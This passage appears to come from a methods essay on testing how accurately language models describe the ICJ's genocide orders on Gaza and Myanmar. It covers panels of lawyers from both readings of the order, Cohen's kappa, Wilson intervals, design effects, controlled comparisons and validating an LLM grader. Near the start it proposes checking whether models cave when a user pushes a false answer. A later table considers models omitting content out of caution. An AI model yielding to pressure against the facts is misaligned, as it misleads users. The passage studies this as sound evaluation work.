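A smaller follow-up could test whether a model changes its account of the order when a user argues. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) includes templates in which the user pushes a false answer by citing an authority, sounding certain, contradicting the model or simply insisting. It also includes harmless requests, such as asking the model to reply with the single word "complete". If the model revised its account as often after these requests as after an argument, the revisions would be due to the extra turn in the conversation rather than the pressure.

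### Grading by lawyers who disagree

The grading panel should include at least two lawyers who hold the rights reading and two who hold the claim reading, none involved in either case. A panel drawn from one side of the dispute would bias the results toward its own view. The graders would not see the model's name, the wording of the question or one another's grades. They would need to know what kind of question was asked, since a one-line reply about the vote need not list every measure.

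The graders would use the scale of wordings set out earlier but mark overstatement and understatement separately, because one answer can contain both. ChatGPT's July 2025 answer, for example, called the order a preliminary finding in support of genocide and also left out the risk. A combined score could hide such errors. If a model overstated the order in 15 per cent of answers and understated it in another 15 per cent, its average score would be zero even though 30 per cent of its answers were wrong.

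Disputed wordings, such as "a plausible risk of genocide", would be recorded separately, because counting them as errors would favour the rights reading and counting them as correct would favour the claim reading. A careful report would leave them out of the error rate and state how common they were. Refusals, and answers that never describe the court's decision, would also be recorded separately, so that a model could not improve its score by avoiding the subject.

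The panel should publish how often its members agreed, and the raw percentage can flatter them. Suppose two lawyers each mark 24 of the same 200 answers as overstated, and they give matching verdicts on 170. That is 85 per cent agreement. But they picked out the same overstated answer only nine times, and most of the matches are answers that neither found remarkable. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

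κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each marked 12 per cent of the answers at random would agree on 0.12² + 0.88², or about 79 per cent, of them. With an observed agreement of 85 per cent, kappa is (0.85 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or about 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. An error rate based on grades like these would be unreliable.

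If lawyers with the same reading agree with each other and differ from the other pair, the wording is probably open to genuine dispute. If the disagreements don't follow this pattern, the marking instructions are probably unclear.

### How precise is an error rate?

Suppose the lawyers settle their differences and find 24 overstatements in 200 independent answers, each to a differently written question. The rate is 12 per cent. Another 200 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different figure, so the report needs a range. The Wilson interval is a common choice for proportions:

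(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.12), n is the number of answers (200), and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval runs from 8.2 to 17.2 per cent. Another model with a rate of 15 per cent on 200 answers would not be clearly worse. The Wilson formula also gives sensible results when errors are rare. If a model made no overstatements in 200 answers, the simplest textbook formula would give a range from zero to zero, as though the model could never make one, while the Wilson formula gives zero to 1.9 per cent.

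The calculation fails if the 200 answers come from 20 questions asked ten times each. A model that misreads a question once is likely to misread it again, so the tenth answer adds much less information than a new question would. In an extreme case, all 24 overstatements could come from three questions, with ten each from two of them and four from the third.

Statisticians allow for this with a "design effect" of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per question and ρ measures how similar the answers to one question are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With ten runs and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 200 answers then carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 5 to 26 per cent.

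Abboud and colleagues faced the same problem, because they built many prompts from each scenario. They randomly resampled whole scenarios, rather than individual answers, 10,000 times and measured how much the scores varied. The same method would work here if each question's answers were kept together across wordings, languages and runs. Writing another 50 questions would be a better use of a limited budget than running the first 20 another 50 times, because it would narrow the confidence interval far more.

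Repeated runs are still useful because they show whether a model is consistent, which asking each question once cannot do.

Two models with the same average score can fail in different ways. One might always fail on the same tenth of the questions and never on the rest, while another might have a one-in-ten chance of failing each time it answers any question. Both would average 90 per cent on a single run. Over five runs, the first would answer 90 per cent of the questions correctly every time, but the second only about 59 per cent (0.9⁵). Users could learn which questions to avoid with the first model but not with the second, where two people might ask the same question and receive contradictory accounts of the order. The test should therefore report the share of questions each model answers correctly on every run, alongside the average.

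### Which comparison isolates which cause?

To test a suspected cause of the errors, researchers have to change one condition and keep the others constant, because an overall error rate would not explain why models make mistakes.

| Suspected cause | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The order withheld or supplied, with search off both times | Errors fall when the model has the order |
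| Summarising | Answers of 300 words and of 50, with the order supplied both times | Errors rise in the short answers |
| Search | A saved set of accurate pages and a saved set that uses the shorthand | Errors follow the pages |
| Leading questions | The neutral wording and each leading one | Errors move in the direction of the question |
| Language | The same question in five languages, with the same English text supplied | Differences remain although the source is identical |
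| Training cut-off | The question about Myanmar's guilt, with search off and on | The answer changes from "undecided" to "yes" |
| Caution | The Gaza order with its real names and with invented ones | The risk and the measures disappear only with the real names |

A full study would use both saved pages and live search. Giving every model the same saved pages makes it easier to find the cause of an error, because live search results change from day to day and may differ between models. Live search gives a better estimate of how often ordinary users get a wrong answer.

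In the first comparison, if a model's errors disappear when it is given the order, then it can read the order, and what it learned in training was faulty or incomplete. This result would not show which articles caused the errors. To find out, researchers would need a model whose developer has published its training data, so that they could count how often "plausible" appears next to "genocide" and how often next to "rights".

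The test with invented names also has a flaw, because a model may recognise the famous text and respond as it would to the real names. Testers could ask it afterwards which case it had read, and exclude the runs in which it guessed correctly.

Comparing Myanmar with Gaza directly does not isolate any single cause. A higher error rate for Gaza could reflect politics, but the Gaza order has also attracted a huge amount of imprecise commentary, and a model can confuse it with the two later orders. Abboud and colleagues also found substantial differences between answers when they kept the countries the same and made harmless changes to only the opening sentence of their prompts. Swapping the countries added another 1.24 points on their 15-point scale. The proposed test needs a similar baseline, such as comparing answers to "What did the ICJ decide?" and "What was the ICJ's decision?", before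 anyone attributes a difference to bias.

### Using another model as the grader

A lawyer who spent three minutes on each answer would need 300 hours to grade 6,000 answers, and the panel has four lawyers. Most researchers would use a language model for the bulk of the grading, as Abboud and colleagues did.

The main grader, Claude Opus 4.5, came from a different developer than any of the models it graded. Because the order of the answers can affect such a grader's scores, it scored each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A second model, GLM-4.7, rescored everything, and both graders rescored some pairs with the countries' names hidden. Two people then assessed 50 pairs without seeing the model's scores. The two graders ranked the tested models consistently, hiding the names made little difference, and the main grader agreed reasonably well with the people.

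Those results are encouraging, but Claude Opus 4.5 only had to judge how far two answers differed from each other. A model grading descriptions of the court's orders would have to detect that an answer uses "claim" where the order uses "rights", and it may have learned the same shorthand as the model it is grading. A second grader trained on much the same news coverage could make the same mistake, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that they were right. Hiding the names would not help much either, because a siege, a court in The Hague and six measures are enough to identify the Gaza case.

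A grader can report nearly the right number of overstatements while flagging some of the wrong answers. Suppose again that 24 of the 200 answers are overstated, and that the grader misses six of them and wrongly flags nine of the other 176, or about 5 per cent. It reports 27 overstatements, or 13.5 per cent, which is close to the true 12 per cent. But a third of the answers it flagged are accurate, so anyone who used its list to study the causes of overstatement would be partly studying accurate answers.

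The lawyers should therefore grade a random sample first, perhaps 300 answers spread across both cases and all five languages. The model would then grade the same answers, given the scale and the text of the order but not the lawyers' grades. Publishing how often the model missed each kind of error, or flagged one that wasn't there, would let readers correct its totals for the remaining 5,700. Any answer the model grades as disputed should go to the lawyers, because a model's judgment is least reliable on that grade.
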